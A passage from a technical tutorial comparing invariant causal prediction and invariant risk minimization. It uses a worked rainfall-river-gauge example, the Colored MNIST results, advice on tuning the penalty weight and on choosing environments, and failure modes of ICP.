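The answer (1/2, 1/2) can be correct, though. If the gauge does move the river, as in the second model of the previous section, IRM has found the causal predictor exactly and ICP has missed a cause. Using IRM with only A and B in effect means assuming that whatever was stable in training will remain stable.

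Adding environment C, where the gauge is noisier, rules out both solutions with v2 = 1/2, because with c = 4 the condition becomes s(s − 1) + v2(5·v2 − 1) = 0. The remaining solutions are (0, 0) and (1, 0), with summed risks of 9 and 3, so IRM returns X1 alone. Arjovsky and colleagues prove a general version of this result for linear models, given enough environments that vary sufficiently.

IRMv1 only approaches this answer as λ grows. Minimising its objective numerically over A, B and C gives:

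| λ | Weight on X1 | Weight on X2 | Risk when c = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ERM) | 0.67 | 0.33 | 11.6 |
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.26 | 7.3 |
| 10 | 0.85 | 0.18 | 4.1 |
| 100 | 0.995 | 0.008 | 0.99 |

Raising λ from 0 to 10 removes less than half of the weight on the gauge, while raising it from 10 to 100 removes nearly all the rest. The right range also depends on the units. Measuring everything in centimetres instead of metres multiplies the risk by 10,000 and the penalty by 100 million, so the same trade-off needs a λ 10,000 times smaller. A value that worked on one regression problem is therefore a poor guide to the right value for the next.

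### The training loop

For a neural network, one training step looks like this:

1. Draw a minibatch (a small random sample) from each environment and split it into two halves.
2. Multiply the network's outputs by w = 1.0 and compute the average loss in each half.
3. Differentiate each of the two losses with respect to w. The product of the two derivatives is the penalty for that environment.
4. Add up the losses and λ times the penalties over the environments, and update the network by gradient descent. Leave w at 1.0.

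Step 4 differentiates a quantity that contains derivatives, so the software must record how it computed them. In PyTorch, this requires setting `create_graph=True` in step 3.

Using two halves avoids a bias. The square of a noisy derivative estimate averages to the true square plus the variance of the noise. For the predictor X1, the true derivative is zero in both A and B, but with minibatches of 100 the squared estimate averages 0.04 in A and 0.16 in B. With λ = 10,000, that would add 2,000 to a total risk of 2, and training could reduce this penalty just by shrinking the predictions. The errors in two independent halves are uncorrelated, so the product of their derivatives averages to the true square. The product can be negative in any one step, which is harmless.

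Arjovsky and colleagues provide a short implementation for a version of the running example, with 10,000 observations per environment and 50,000 steps. The code multiplies the loss by 0.00001 instead of multiplying the penalty by 100,000. The minimum is the same, but the gradients stay manageable.

Starting with a large λ is risky because the objective isn't convex. In the running example, the useless predictor (0, 0) has no penalty, and when λ is large there is a local minimum right beside it. Gradient descent from small initial weights can get stuck there. The usual remedy is a warm-up, in which λ stays small or zero until the network has learned to predict, then jumps to its full value. For Colored MNIST, an image task described below, *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?* (2023) gives the standard settings as 190 warm-up epochs (passes through the data) out of 500, followed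 by a λ of one million. With smaller batches, 50 warm-up epochs out of 200 were enough.

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) reports that IRM was quite sensitive to the timing of the jump in the penalty weight λ, and that raising it after about 100 epochs worked best on Colored MNIST. An exponential schedule did significantly worse than a sudden jump. The paper's explanation is that the network first has to learn a range of predictive features before the penalty can select the stable ones. It suggests raising λ when the network starts to overfit the training data, which can be detected without test data. This is a hypothesis based mainly on one synthetic task.

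*Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (2022) uses a simpler recipe of 400 steps of ERM followed by 200 steps with the penalty. It reports that lowering the learning rate when the penalty is introduced seemed to make training more stable, but it presents both as observations that still need proper experiments.

### Experiments from 2019

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on two synthetic problems. The first is a larger version of the running example, with ten causes and ten effects of the target and 1,000 observations from each of three environments. It has eight variants, which differ in whether there is a hidden common cause, whether the noise in Y changes between environments, and whether the method receives the variables themselves or a scrambled mixture of them. IRM estimated the weights more accurately than ERM and ICP in all eight, and its errors were usually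 orders of magnitude smaller than ERM's. ICP rejected most variables, including true causes.

This comparison puts ICP at a disadvantage because only one of the eight variants meets its assumptions. That variant has constant noise in Y, unscrambled variables and no hidden common cause. The experiment supports the claim that IRM can handle conditions that ICP excludes, but gives little evidence about which is better when both apply.

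The second problem, Colored MNIST, became a standard test for methods of this kind. It starts from MNIST, a well-known collection of handwritten digits, and changes each picture as follows:

1. Give the picture a preliminary label of 0 if the digit is 0 to 4, and 1 if it is 5 to 9.
2. Flip the label with probability 25%. The result is the final label, which the network must predict.
3. Choose a colour that matches the final label (green for 0, red for 1), then switch it with a probability that depends on the environment. This probability is 20% in one training environment, 10% in the other and 90% in the test environment.

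The causal structure is the same as in the running example. The digit affects the label, as the rainfall affects the river, and the label affects the colour, as the river affects the gauge. The colour is noisier in one training environment than in the other, so the two environments resemble A and C rather than A and B, and IRM can use this difference.

A rule based only on the digit is right 75% of the time in every environment. A rule based only on colour is right 80% and 90% of the time in the two training environments, but 10% of the time in the test environment. ERM favours the colour rule because it has the lower training error.

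The penalty changes this if λ is large enough. A classifier that uses only the colour, and gives the label it indicates the pooled probability of 85%, is overconfident by five percentage points in one environment and underconfident by five in the other. Scaling its scores down would reduce the loss in the first environment, and scaling them up would reduce it in the second. The penalty is the squared derivative of the loss with respect to this scale, and it is about 0.0075 in each environment. The colour classifier's average cross-entropy is 0.42, compared with 0.56 for a classifier that uses only the digit and has no penalty, so the digit classifier has the better IRMv1 objective only if λ is above about 19. Classifiers that mix the two features can have smaller penalties, which is one reason why λ needs to be much larger than that in practice.

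Arjovsky and colleagues trained small networks with each objective and reported the mean and standard deviation over ten runs. The greyscale model is an oracle because its images had the colour removed in advance.

| Method | Accuracy in training environments (%) | Accuracy in test environment (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4 ± 0.2 | 17.1 ± 0.6 |
| IRM | 70.8 ± 0.9 | 66.9 ± 2.5 |
| ERM on greyscale pictures | 73.5 ± 0.2 | 73.0 ± 0.4 |
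| Best possible invariant classifier | 75 | 75 |
| Random guessing | 50 | 50 |

ERM did far worse than chance in the test environment. Its accuracy in the training environments was 87.4%, which suggests that the network had also memorised some of the noisy labels, because no rule based on digit and colour can be right more than 85% of the time on new pictures from those environments.

IRM closed most of the gap, but its accuracy was still about four points lower in the test environment than in training. The greyscale model's accuracy hardly changed, so the IRM network probably still used the colour a little. The relation between its scores and the labels also differed between environments, mostly at extreme scores. Arjovsky and colleagues suspect that there were too few pictures with such scores to estimate the difference.

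This was a striking result in 2019, because the two environment labels were IRM's only information about which feature was spurious. But the task is easy in some respects, because it has a single binary spurious feature whose reliability differs between the training environments by design. Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledge that a form of domain adaptation that matches the distribution of features within each class could in principle do equally well. It would work because the mix of digits and the frequency of each label are the same in all three environments, which is rarely true of real data.

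### Choosing λ

On Colored MNIST, choosing λ in the usual way, by trying several values and keeping the one that does best on held-out data, favours models that rely on colour. If the held-out pictures come from the training environments, colour predicts the label better than shape does, so a λ near zero scores best. Holding out a whole environment doesn't help either, because colour is still right 80% or 90% of the time in whichever one is left out, and training then has only one environment, with no other to compare it with.

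For their first synthetic problem, Arjovsky and colleagues chose λ by cross-validation on the environment with the largest noise. This is sensible when one available environment is much more extreme than the others, since a predictor that relies on unstable features will do badly there.

On Colored MNIST, researchers usually choose λ with data from the test environment. *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* calls this standard and says that the range of values to try was also chosen by test performance, as in earlier work. *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (2022) and *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) select their settings in the same way. The resulting accuracy shows what a method can achieve when labelled data from the new conditions is available, but it is too optimistic as a forecast of performance without such data.

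The ranges of λ vary widely. *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* tries values from 50 to 5,000, *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* from 10 to 100,000, and *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma* (2022) from 1,000 to 100,000. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) does use held-out data from the training environments, but considers only values between 10,000 and 100,000. This avoids the problem of λ near zero, but excluding such values in advance is reasonable only if one already knows there is a spurious feature to remove.

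For a new problem, the best option is probably to set aside an environment in which the suspected spurious relation is much weaker or reversed, and choose λ there. In the cow example, a few hundred labelled pictures of cows on beaches and camels on grass would be enough. These pictures can't also serve as the final test, because λ was chosen using them.

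## What each method requires of the data

ICP and IRM require different things of the environments, and neither is less demanding in every case. In the running example, environments A and B suit ICP but lead IRM to a wrong answer. With two other pairs of environments, IRM finds the cause and ICP returns nothing.

### The running example with other environments

In environment A, the noise variances for rainfall (a), the river (b) and the gauge (c) are all 1. Environment B raises a to 4, environment C raises c, and environment D raises b.

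Only the gauge's noise differs between A and C. The river level has variance a + b = 2 in both, so ICP accepts the empty set. It also accepts {X1}, which has a coefficient of 1 and a residual variance of 1 in each environment. It rejects {X2}, whose coefficient falls from 2/3 to 1/3, and {X1, X2}, whose coefficients change from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.8, 0.2). The two accepted sets have no variable in common, so ICP returns the empty set.

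For IRM, a linear predictor v1·X1 + v2·X2 with s = v1 + v2 has to satisfy the condition from the previous section in every environment:

s(s − 1)·a + v2(v2 − 1)·b + v2²·c = 0

Subtracting the equation for A from the one for C leaves 3·v2² = 0. The gauge therefore gets no weight, and s is 0 or 1. Always predicting zero has a total risk of 4 and predicting X1 has a total risk of 2, so IRM returns (1, 0).

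Between A and D, the river's own noise changes. The coefficient of X1 is still 1, but the residual variance rises from 1 to 4, so ICP rejects the true parent. It also rejects the other three sets and again returns nothing. For IRM, subtracting the two equations leaves 3·v2(v2 − 1) = 0, so v2 is 0 or 1. If v2 were 1, s(s − 1) would have to be −1, which no real s satisfies, so v2 is 0 and IRM again returns (1, 0).

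| Environments | Sets that ICP accepts | ICP returns | IRM returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | {X1}, {X1, X2} | {X1} | (1/2, 1/2) |
| A, C | empty set, {X1} | nothing | (1, 0) |
| A, D | none | nothing | (1, 0) |
| A, B, C | {X1} | {X1} | (1, 0) |
| A, B, C, D | none | nothing | (1, 0) |

Arjovsky and colleagues motivate IRM with an example that combines B and D. It has the same three equations, with c = 1 and with a and b both equal to 10 in the first environment and 20 in the second. The best weights on X1 and X2 are (1/11, 10/11) in the first environment and (1/21, 20/21) in the second. ICP rejects every set because b changes, while IRM finds the weights (1, 0).

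The notation in that example is inconsistent. The weight on X2 is given as σ/(σ + 1), which is correct only if σ is the variance, but the equations write the variance as σ². Reading σ as the standard deviation gives a weight of 0.76 in the first environment instead of 0.91.

### Three strengths of invariance

The methods differ on D because they require different things to stay fixed. The requirement has three versions, and in each, S can be a set of variables or the output of a representation.

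- *Distribution*: Y given S has the same distribution in every environment. ICP assumes this of the parents.
- *Mean*: the average of Y given S is the same in every environment. This is the constraint in IRM if the final predictor can be any function.
- *Linear weights*: the best linear predictor of Y from S has the same weights in every environment. This is the constraint if the final predictor has to be linear.

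The following table shows whether {X1} remains invariant in each sense after various changes to the river.

| What happens between environments | Distribution | Mean | Linear weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainfall varies more, or the gauge is noisier | yes | yes | yes |
| The river's own noise has a larger variance | no | yes | yes |
| Y = X1 + noise becomes Y = X1 + (X1² − 1)/2 + noise | no | no | yes |
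| Y = X1 + noise becomes Y = 2·X1 + noise | no | no | no |
| Y = X1² + noise throughout, but average rainfall rises | yes | yes | no |

In the third row, X1 is normal with mean 0 and variance 1 in both environments. The best straight line is then Y = X1 both before and after the river's mechanism changes, so a linear method can't detect the change, even though the average river level at X1 = 3 rises from 3 to 7.

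The last row shows the opposite error. The river's equation never changes, but the slope of the best-fitting line is twice the average rainfall, so the slope differs between a dry country and a wet one. A representation that can compute X1² solves this problem.

For linear relations, then, each requirement implies the next, but for curved ones the last can fail when the other two hold.

The two standard tests in ICP fall between these definitions, because they compare the linear coefficients and the residual variance. Zhang, Mazumder and Taeb (2026), in *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-Environment Data*, call this combination least-squares coefficient-and-risk invariance and build a new method on it. It is weaker than invariance of the whole distribution. In an example from Peters and colleagues, each value of the rainfall in a second environment is multiplied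 at random by 0 or √2. The variances of the rainfall and the river level stay the same, so tests that compare variances can't reject the empty set. However, the river level no longer has a normal distribution, which a test of the whole distribution could detect.

A weaker requirement allows more kinds of environment, but each environment then rules out fewer sets of predictors. For example, ICP can identify X1 from A and B only because it also compares variances.

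Whether a method selects variables or learns a representation does not determine which form of invariance it requires. The method in *Causality Pursuit from Heterogeneous Environments via Neural Adversarial Invariance Learning* (Gu, Fang and colleagues, 2024) selects variables, as ICP does, but assumes only that the conditional mean is invariant. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (Patel, 2026) compares distributions with kernels, functions that measure how similar two values are. The kernel applied to Y determines how strong the test is. A Gaussian kernel compares whole distributions, while a linear kernel compares only their means.

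### The requirements side by side

| | ICP | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Every parent of Y is a column in the data | The causes can be computed from the inputs |
| Y's own equation | Fixed, including the noise | Mean given the parents is fixed, noise variance can change |
| Hidden common causes of Y and its parents | None in the standard version | None in the proof |
| Functional form | Linear, or nonlinear with a suitable test | Any in practice, linear in the proof |
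| Distribution of the noise | Normal, for the exact test and the identification theorems | Any with mean zero |
| What must differ between environments | The parents | The relation between Y and its descendants |
| Number of environments | Two can be enough | Two can be enough, but the proof needs many more |
| If they differ too little | Returns fewer variables | Can keep spurious features |

If the data contained X1 + X2 and X1 − X2 instead of X1 and X2, no subset of these two columns would be invariant across environments A, B and C, so ICP would reject every set. IRM would still recover X1 by giving each column a weight of 1/2, which cancels X2. If the data contained only the sum, IRM couldn't separate X1 from X2 either.

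ICP can tolerate a few interventions on the target if one knows roughly how many there are. Peters and colleagues suggest choosing a maximum number V of affected environments, without specifying which ones, and accepting a set if it is invariant across some group of environments that leaves out at most V. In the running example, with all four environments and V = 1, {X1} passes in A, B and C, and no other set passes in any three environments, so ICP outputs {X1} instead of nothing. This reduces power, since each set now has several chances to pass.

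IRM allows the noise of Y to change in every environment, but it allows no more of the other interventions on Y than ICP does. Arjovsky and colleagues define a valid environment as one that leaves the mean of Y given its parents unchanged, keeps its variance within a finite range and has no causal loops. ICP allows loops among variables other than Y, and the equations of those variables can change completely between environments.

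**Hidden common causes.** Suppose that a hidden variable H, say the strength of a storm, affects both the rainfall and the river:

- H = noise with variance 1
- X1 = H + noise with variance a
- Y = X1 + H + noise with variance b

Regressing Y on X1 gives a coefficient of 1 + 1/(1 + a), because rainfall is also a sign of a strong storm. The coefficient is 1.5 when a = 1 and 1.2 when a = 4, so {X1} is not invariant even though the river's equation does not change. If X1 is the only input, the zero predictor is the only one that satisfies IRM's constraint.

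ICP remains valid when a hidden variable affects both Y and one of Y's effects. For example, debris that raises a river's level and also jams its gauge does not change the relation between rainfall and river level.

Peters and colleagues also describe a version of ICP that allows hidden variables like H. It accepts a set if there are coefficients γ for which Y − Xγ has the same distribution in every environment, without requiring this remainder to be independent of the predictors. In the example, Y − γ·X1 has variance (2 − γ)² + (1 − γ)²·a + b, which depends on a unless γ = 1, the true coefficient. The environments must not influence H. The software can no longer find γ by regression, and in general it has to search a grid of values, which takes time exponential in the number of predictors.

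Faster methods exist, but they restrict the interventions. Zhang and colleagues mention Causal Dantzig and NegDRO, which allow hidden common causes but assume that interventions add something to the variables and that the whole system is linear.

**Functional form.** Nonlinear ICP has the same guarantee as the linear version if its test is valid, but a valid test is hard to design. Patel tried two natural designs for a kernel test with a nominal error rate of 5%. One wrongly rejected invariant sets 49% of the time, and the other always did. The error rate of Patel's final design is still above 5%.

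Arjovsky and colleagues tried to extend their linear theorem for IRM to nonlinear representations but could not. *Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization* notes that their 2019 paper proved nothing about the solution of IRM's original two-level problem, and that no one had yet proved that this solution minimises the worst-case risk.

Nonlinear methods also need environments whose feature values overlap. If it rains between 0 and 10 mm a day in one country and between 50 and 100 mm in another, no amount of data from the two can show whether their rivers respond the same way to the same rainfall. A linear model avoids this problem by assuming that one line fits both ranges.

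### Which environments identify the parents

People often say that the environments must be "diverse enough". Patel splits this into two conditions:

- *Parent activation*: no set that leaves out a parent of Y is invariant.
- *Descendant activation*: no set that includes a descendant of Y is invariant.

If both hold and no environment changes Y's equation, the invariant sets are exactly those that contain every parent of Y and none of its descendants. There is usually more than one, because a set stays invariant when we add a variable that is not a descendant of Y, such as rainfall in a neighbouring valley. The set of parents is the smallest invariant set and is contained in all the others.

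In the running example, A and B together satisfy the condition on parents but fail the one on descendants, because {X1, X2} is invariant. A and C together satisfy the condition on descendants but fail the one on parents, because the empty set is invariant.

This explains most of the difference between the two methods. ICP needs only parent activation, because every invariant set then contains all the parents, and so does the intersection. IRM looks for the invariant predictor with the lowest risk. If it chose among sets of variables, it would need only descendant activation, because once the descendants are gone, nothing predicts Y better than its parents. (The change must show up in the mean of Y, and IRM can also combine variables in ways that create further invariant predictors, so for IRM this is only a rule of thumb.)

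*Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* reports that the comparison between IRM and ERM depends on the mechanism that generated the data. The rainfall example helps to explain why, since the two methods give the same predictor when only the rainfall changes but different predictors when the gauge changes.

Too little variation also affects the two methods differently. Zhang and colleagues point out that IRM and several related methods can then include variables that aren't causes, and aren't guaranteed to find even some of the true causes. ICP still controls its rate of false selections.

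#### Interventions that are sufficient for ICP

Peters and colleagues prove two theorems about when ICP can find all the parents, given unlimited data. Both assume a linear model with normal noise.

The first, their Theorem 2, covers three kinds of experiment, any one of which is enough:

1. For every variable except Y, there is an environment that fixes that variable alone at a value other than its usual mean.
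2. For every variable except Y, there is an environment that changes the noise of that variable alone, by rescaling or shifting it.
3. There are just two environments, and in the second the noise of every variable except Y is rescaled or shifted by its own random amount.

The last case is meant for crude interventions, such as deleting a gene in a way that also disturbs other genes. In the running example, A, B and C satisfy the second condition, because B changes the noise of X1 and C changes that of X2.

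But A and B are already enough, by Theorem 3. It requires a single intervention, on the youngest parent of Y, meaning a parent that doesn't influence any other parent. Every other parent must have a direct effect on this one, and the coefficients must not take special values that make effects cancel. X1 is the only parent of the river level, so it is the youngest. Intervening on a descendant, as in C, only helps to rule out that descendant.

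Cancellation is a real possibility in designed experiments, as another example from the same paper shows:

- P = noise
- Q = −P + noise
- Y = P + Q + noise

The noise terms of P and Q have the same distribution. Without any intervention, P cancels out and Y is the sum of Q's noise and its own. Fixing P at 0 leaves the same sum, and fixing Q at 0 makes Y the sum of P and its own noise. Y therefore has the same distribution in all three environments, so the empty set is invariant and ICP identifies neither parent, although the experimenter has intervened on both. Fixing Q at any other value would have changed the mean of Y and avoided the problem, which is why the theorem excludes interventions that fix a variable at its usual mean.

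Patel describes a less contrived case, in which the effect of the parents levels off. If a shift in one parent pushes Y to its maximum, changes in the other parents no longer affect Y, so the data can't show that those parents are causes of Y.

#### The number of environments for IRM

Theorem 9 in Arjovsky and colleagues' paper gives the corresponding result for IRM. It assumes that Y is a linear function of some causes plus zero-mean noise that is independent of those causes. The inputs can be a linear mixture of the causes and other variables, as long as a linear map can recover the causes from the inputs. The theorem does not require normally distributed noise or a particular kind of intervention.

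The theorem concerns a linear representation Φ of d inputs with rank r, which is the number of independent directions that it keeps. If an invariant predictor exists on top of Φ in the training environments, it is also invariant in all other valid environments, provided that the number of training environments is more than

d − r + d/r

and that they are in what the paper calls linear general position. With 10 inputs, this means more than 19 environments for a representation of rank 1, and more than 7 at rank 5. A higher rank helps only if an invariant representation of that rank exists. With five causes among the ten inputs, keeping the five causes would be one.

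General position means that the environments differ in enough directions. For each environment, take the vector

E[XXᵀ]x − E[Xε]

where X is the vector of inputs and ε is the noise in Y. For every nonzero x, these vectors must span more than d − r dimensions. The paper proves that almost all choices of the matrices E[XXᵀ] meet this requirement.

However, interventions on a small causal model don't produce arbitrary matrices. In the running example, x = (−1, 1) gives the vector (0, c) in every environment. These vectors all point in the same direction, so environments that change only a, b and c can't satisfy the condition at rank 1, however many there are. IRM still finds the right answer from A and C, which the theorem doesn't explain.

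Arjovsky and colleagues call the theorem pessimistic and say that two environments are often enough in their experiments. They suspect that only the causal representation can match two environments in such problems, but they leave the question open. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* examines how many environments are needed in a more specific model, which a later section covers.

### Choosing the environments

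Sometimes the environments are obvious, as with hospitals or the arms of an experiment. If there is only one large dataset, the analyst has to split it using a variable that Y doesn't influence. A random split doesn't help because both halves have the same distribution. If the splitting variable has a direct effect on Y, it must also be among the candidate variables. Peters and colleagues expect more power when the splitting variable is not a parent of Y.

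Splitting the data on a descendant of Y can produce a wrong answer with high confidence. Suppose we split the data from environment A into days when the gauge reads above average and all other days.

- The average river level is 0.92 in one group and −0.92 in the other, so ICP rejects the empty set.
- At average rainfall, the mean river level is 0.56 in one group and −0.56 in the other, so ICP rejects {X1}, the true parent.
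- The regression on X2 has a slope of 2/3, no intercept and a residual variance of 2/3 in both groups, so ICP accepts {X2}.
- The regression on X1 and X2 is also the same in both, so ICP accepts {X1, X2}.

ICP returns {X2}, which would mean that the gauge affects the river. IRM also fails, because (X1 + X2)/2 is the best predictor in both groups.

Splitting the same data on rainfall instead makes ICP return {X1}. The calculation is much the same, and the data alone aren't enough to determine which split is legitimate. That depends on knowing that the river doesn't affect the rain. An analyst who isn't sure of this would be safer splitting on another variable, such as the date or the site.

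Trying several ways of grouping the data into environments and keeping the most interesting result isn't safe. Peters and colleagues allow combining results from several groupings, but only with a stricter significance level to account for the extra tests.

#### Inferring environments without labels

If nobody recorded where the data came from, an algorithm can try to construct environments itself. One approach has three steps:

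1. Train an ordinary classifier, called the reference.
2. Split the data into the two groups that make the IRM penalty of the reference as large as possible.
3. Run IRM with these groups as the environments.

Colored MNIST, in which the digits are red or green, shows why inferring environments from a reference model can work. Ordinary training on this task produces a reference model that relies mainly on colour. The split that most violates invariance for a colour classifier puts images whose colour matches the label in one group and the rest in the other. Colour is then right 100% of the time in one group and 0% in the other, while the digit is right 75% of the time in both. These groups are better environments for IRM than the original ones.

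This split works because it depends only on whether the colour was switched, and the switch was random and independent of both the digit and the label. It seems to break the rule against splitting on anything that Y influences only because it uses the label.

If the reference model relied on the digit instead, the same procedure would separate pictures whose digit matches the label from those whose digit doesn't. The digit would predict the label correctly 100% of the time in one group and 0% in the other, while colour would do so 85% of the time in both, so IRM would keep the colour. This would probably happen if 5% of the labels were flipped instead of 25%, because the digit would then be a better predictor than colour.

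The method assumes that the features ordinary training finds first are spurious. Some such assumption is unavoidable because pooled data without environment labels amounts to a single environment.

### The 2019 simulation, setup by setup

Arjovsky and colleagues' simulation against ICP and ERM, which the previous section introduced, is a useful test of these requirements, because its eight setups switch them on and off. The three environments have e = 0.2, 2 and 5, where e is a number that scales some of the noise. A setup's name has three letters:

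- F (fully observed) or P (partially observed, with a hidden common cause)
- O (homoskedastic, so that the noise in Y is constant) or E (heteroskedastic, so that it changes with e)
- U (unscrambled inputs) or S (scrambled inputs)

The paper's formulas for the homoskedastic (O) and heteroskedastic (E) settings are swapped. They give the noise in Y a variance of e² in the homoskedastic setting and 1 in the heteroskedastic setting. The released code matches the names, multiplying the noise in Y by e in the heteroskedastic setting and the noise in the effects by e in the homoskedastic setting. The following table follows the code. Its last column does not consider the number or position of the environments.

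| Setup | Hidden common cause | Noise in Y | Inputs | ICP's assumptions | Assumptions of IRM's theorem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOU | no | constant | separate | hold | hold |
| FOS | no | constant | scrambled | broken | hold |
| FEU | no | changes | separate | broken | hold |
| FES | no | changes | scrambled | broken | hold |
| POU | yes | constant | separate | broken | broken |
| POS | yes | constant | scrambled | broken | broken |
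| PEU | yes | changes | separate | broken | broken |
| PES | yes | changes | scrambled | broken | broken |

ICP did worse than IRM in all eight setups. Its errors were large on the weights of the causes and small on the weights of the effects, as expected from a method that returns few variables. ICP gives each variable it leaves out a weight of zero, which is correct for an effect but wrong for a cause.

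In FEU and FES, the causes and the noise in Y change together across environments, as in the paper's motivating example, so ICP should reject the true parents. In FOS and POS, no column is a cause. FOU is the one fair comparison. There, the scale of the causes and the noise in the effects both change with e while Y's equation stays fixed, much as in A, B and C, so in principle ICP has the variation it needs.

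The four setups with a hidden common cause are a milder test of IRM than they appear, even though they break the assumptions of its own theorem too. The code divides the hidden variable's random weights by the number of inputs, so the hidden variable causes only a small bias. It also grows with e at the same rate as the other noise in the causes, so a regression on the true causes has the same small bias in every environment and looks invariant. By contrast, in the storm example above, the rainfall's own noise changes while the storm's strength doesn't, so the coefficient moves from 1.5 to 1.2 and IRM has no invariant coefficient to find.

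The simulation also has only three environments, far fewer than the theorem requires. With 20 inputs, the theorem requires more than 39 environments at rank 1, or more than 12 at rank 10. IRM's success here is evidence that it can work with few environments in linear problems of this kind, where a single number e controls all the changes, but the theorem gives no reason to expect the same elsewhere.

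## When invariant causal prediction returns too little or cannot finish

ICP often returns no variables, and with a few dozen candidates it may never finish. When the output is empty, the list of accepted sets usually shows why.

| Accepted sets | Likely meaning | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The empty set, perhaps with others | Y does not detectably change between environments | Environments that act on causes of Y, more data, less pooling |
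| Non-empty sets with no variable in common | Y changes, but different sets can each account for it | Environments that act directly on the suspected parents, more data, fewer candidates |
| None | No set of candidates accounts for the change in Y | Look for an environment that changed Y's own equation, a missing variable or a curved relation |

### The empty set passes

If the test accepts the empty set, the search can stop, because the intersection of the accepted sets is empty whichever other sets are accepted. Only the gauge changes between environments A and C, so no amount of data would help. More data helps only if the environments affect Y and the test is too weak to detect the effect.

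This outcome is common. Mogensen, Thams and Peters (2022), in *Invariant Ancestry Search*, compared normal yeast with strains that each lack one gene. For 3,631 of the 6,170 genes, they could not reject the hypothesis that the gene's activity has the same distribution in both groups. They tested at the very strict significance level of 10⁻¹², so some of these genes probably do differ a little between the groups.

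Too much pooling can also hide a change. Suppose the rainfall variance is 0.5 in one country and 1.5 in another, and we merge equal amounts of data from the two to compare with environment A. The merged rainfall variance is 1, the same as in A, so a test that compares variances can't reject the empty set. If we keep the countries separate, the river's variance is 1.5, 2 and 2.5 in the three environments, and with enough data the test rejects the empty set.

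Adding an environment never removes a variable from the output if data are unlimited and the environment does not change Y's equation. In a finite sample, however, splitting the data into more environments reduces the statistical power of each comparison.

### The accepted sets have nothing in common

Sometimes this is only a lack of data, as in A and B with 100 observations each, where the test accepts {X2} about half the time. In other cases the problem is permanent. Add cloud cover to the river example and leave out the gauge:

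- W = cloud cover, with variance 1 in one environment and 4 in the other
- X1 = W + noise with variance 1
- Y = X1 + noise with variance 1

The river's variance is 3 in one environment and 6 in the other, so ICP rejects the empty set. In both environments, regressing Y on W gives a coefficient of 1 and a residual variance of 2, and regressing Y on X1 gives a coefficient of 1 and a residual variance of 1. ICP accepts {W}, {X1} and {W, X1}, but no variable is in all three sets, so it returns nothing. The change starts in the clouds (W) and reaches the river (Y) only through the rain (X1), so either W or X1 accounts for it.

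Mogensen and colleagues derived an exact rule for which parents ICP can find with unlimited data, assuming no hidden variables, no intervention on Y and no effects that happen to cancel. ICP returns a parent of Y if and only if the environments act directly on that parent or on one of its direct effects that is itself a direct or indirect cause of Y. Here the environments act only on the clouds, so ICP doesn't return rainfall. Adding an environment with cloud seeding, which changes the rainfall for a given cloud cover, would rule out {W} and make ICP return {X1}.

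Removing candidate variables before running ICP can also help. The Markov boundary of Y consists of its parents, its children and the children's other parents. Once these are known, no other variable helps to predict Y. In this example the boundary contains only X1, and running ICP on it returns {X1}. Mogensen and colleagues note that running ICP on the boundary never returns less than running it on all the variables, if the boundary is correct.

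### Every set fails

If ICP's assumptions hold, the probability that the test rejects every set is at most α, because one of those sets is the true parents. Rejecting every set is therefore evidence that an assumption is false. More data won't help and usually strengthens the rejection.

One possible reason that no set passes is that an environment, such as D, changes Y's equation. Dropping environments until a set passes would invalidate the error rate. The relaxation from the previous section avoids this problem by accepting a set if it passes in some group of environments that leaves out at most V. If at most V environments are affected, one of these groups contains only unaffected environments, so running each test at level α keeps the chance of wrongly rejecting the true parents at most α.

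Leaving out up to V environments requires more computation and reduces statistical power. With ten environments and V = 2, each set needs up to 56 tests. With two environments and V = 1, some groups contain a single environment, so every set passes. Three environments can also be too few. With A, B and D and V = 1, the empty set passes once A is left out, because the river's variance is 5 in both B and D. ICP then returns nothing, although A and B alone would have identified X1.

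### When the output is wrong

A hidden common cause often leads to an empty output. In the storm example from the previous section, the environments change the rainfall's own noise and no set is invariant. If the environments act further upstream, ICP can return the wrong variable instead. Let a hidden storm H affect both rainfall and river:

- W = cloud cover, with variance 1 in one environment and 4 in the other
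- X1 = W + H + noise
- Y = X1 + H + noise

H and the noise terms have variance 1. Regressing Y on X1 alone gives a coefficient of 1.33 in the first environment and 1.17 in the second, so ICP rejects {X1}, even though X1 is the only observed parent of Y. ICP accepts {W}, where the coefficient is 1 in both environments, and {W, X1}, where the coefficients are −0.5 for W and 1.5 for X1 in both. It returns the intersection of the accepted sets, which is {W}.

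Cloud cover is only an indirect cause of the river level. The confidence intervals are worse than the selection because they lie around 1 and −0.5, while the true coefficient of W in Y's equation is zero.

Peters and colleagues prove that mistakes of this kind are limited. If some set is invariant, then with probability at least 1 − α the output contains only ancestors of Y, even with hidden variables. The result assumes that no effects cancel exactly and that nothing in the system influences the environment. To prove it, they start with an invariant set and remove the variables that are not ancestors of Y, beginning with the one furthest downstream. The set stays invariant at each step, so the remaining set is invariant and contains only ancestors. A valid test accepts this set with probability at least 1 − α, and the output then lies within it.

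If no set is invariant, ICP depends on the test to reject every set. With 100 observations from each of environments A and D, the test nearly always rejects the empty set, {X1} and {X1, X2}. But the river's total variance goes from 2 to 5, as it does between A and B, so the test again accepts {X2} about half the time. When it does, {X2} is the only accepted set, and ICP reports that the gauge affects the river. With 1,000 observations from each, the test almost always rejects {X2} too, and the output is empty.

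One safeguard is to ignore the output unless at least one set fits well. In their own analysis of the yeast data, Peters and colleagues made a prediction only if the best set had a p-value above 0.1. They counted a prediction as correct if deleting the predicted cause pushed the target gene's activity into the lowest or highest 1% of its normal range. With Method II, six of eight predictions were correct. Lowering the cut-off to 0.01 gave 21 predictions, of which nine were correct. Method I's accuracy did not fall (three of four correct, then six of seven), but it made too few predictions to conclude much. In the A and D example, I roughly calculate that requiring a p-value above 0.1 would reduce the rate of wrong answers only from about a half to about a third.

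### Searching for ancestors instead

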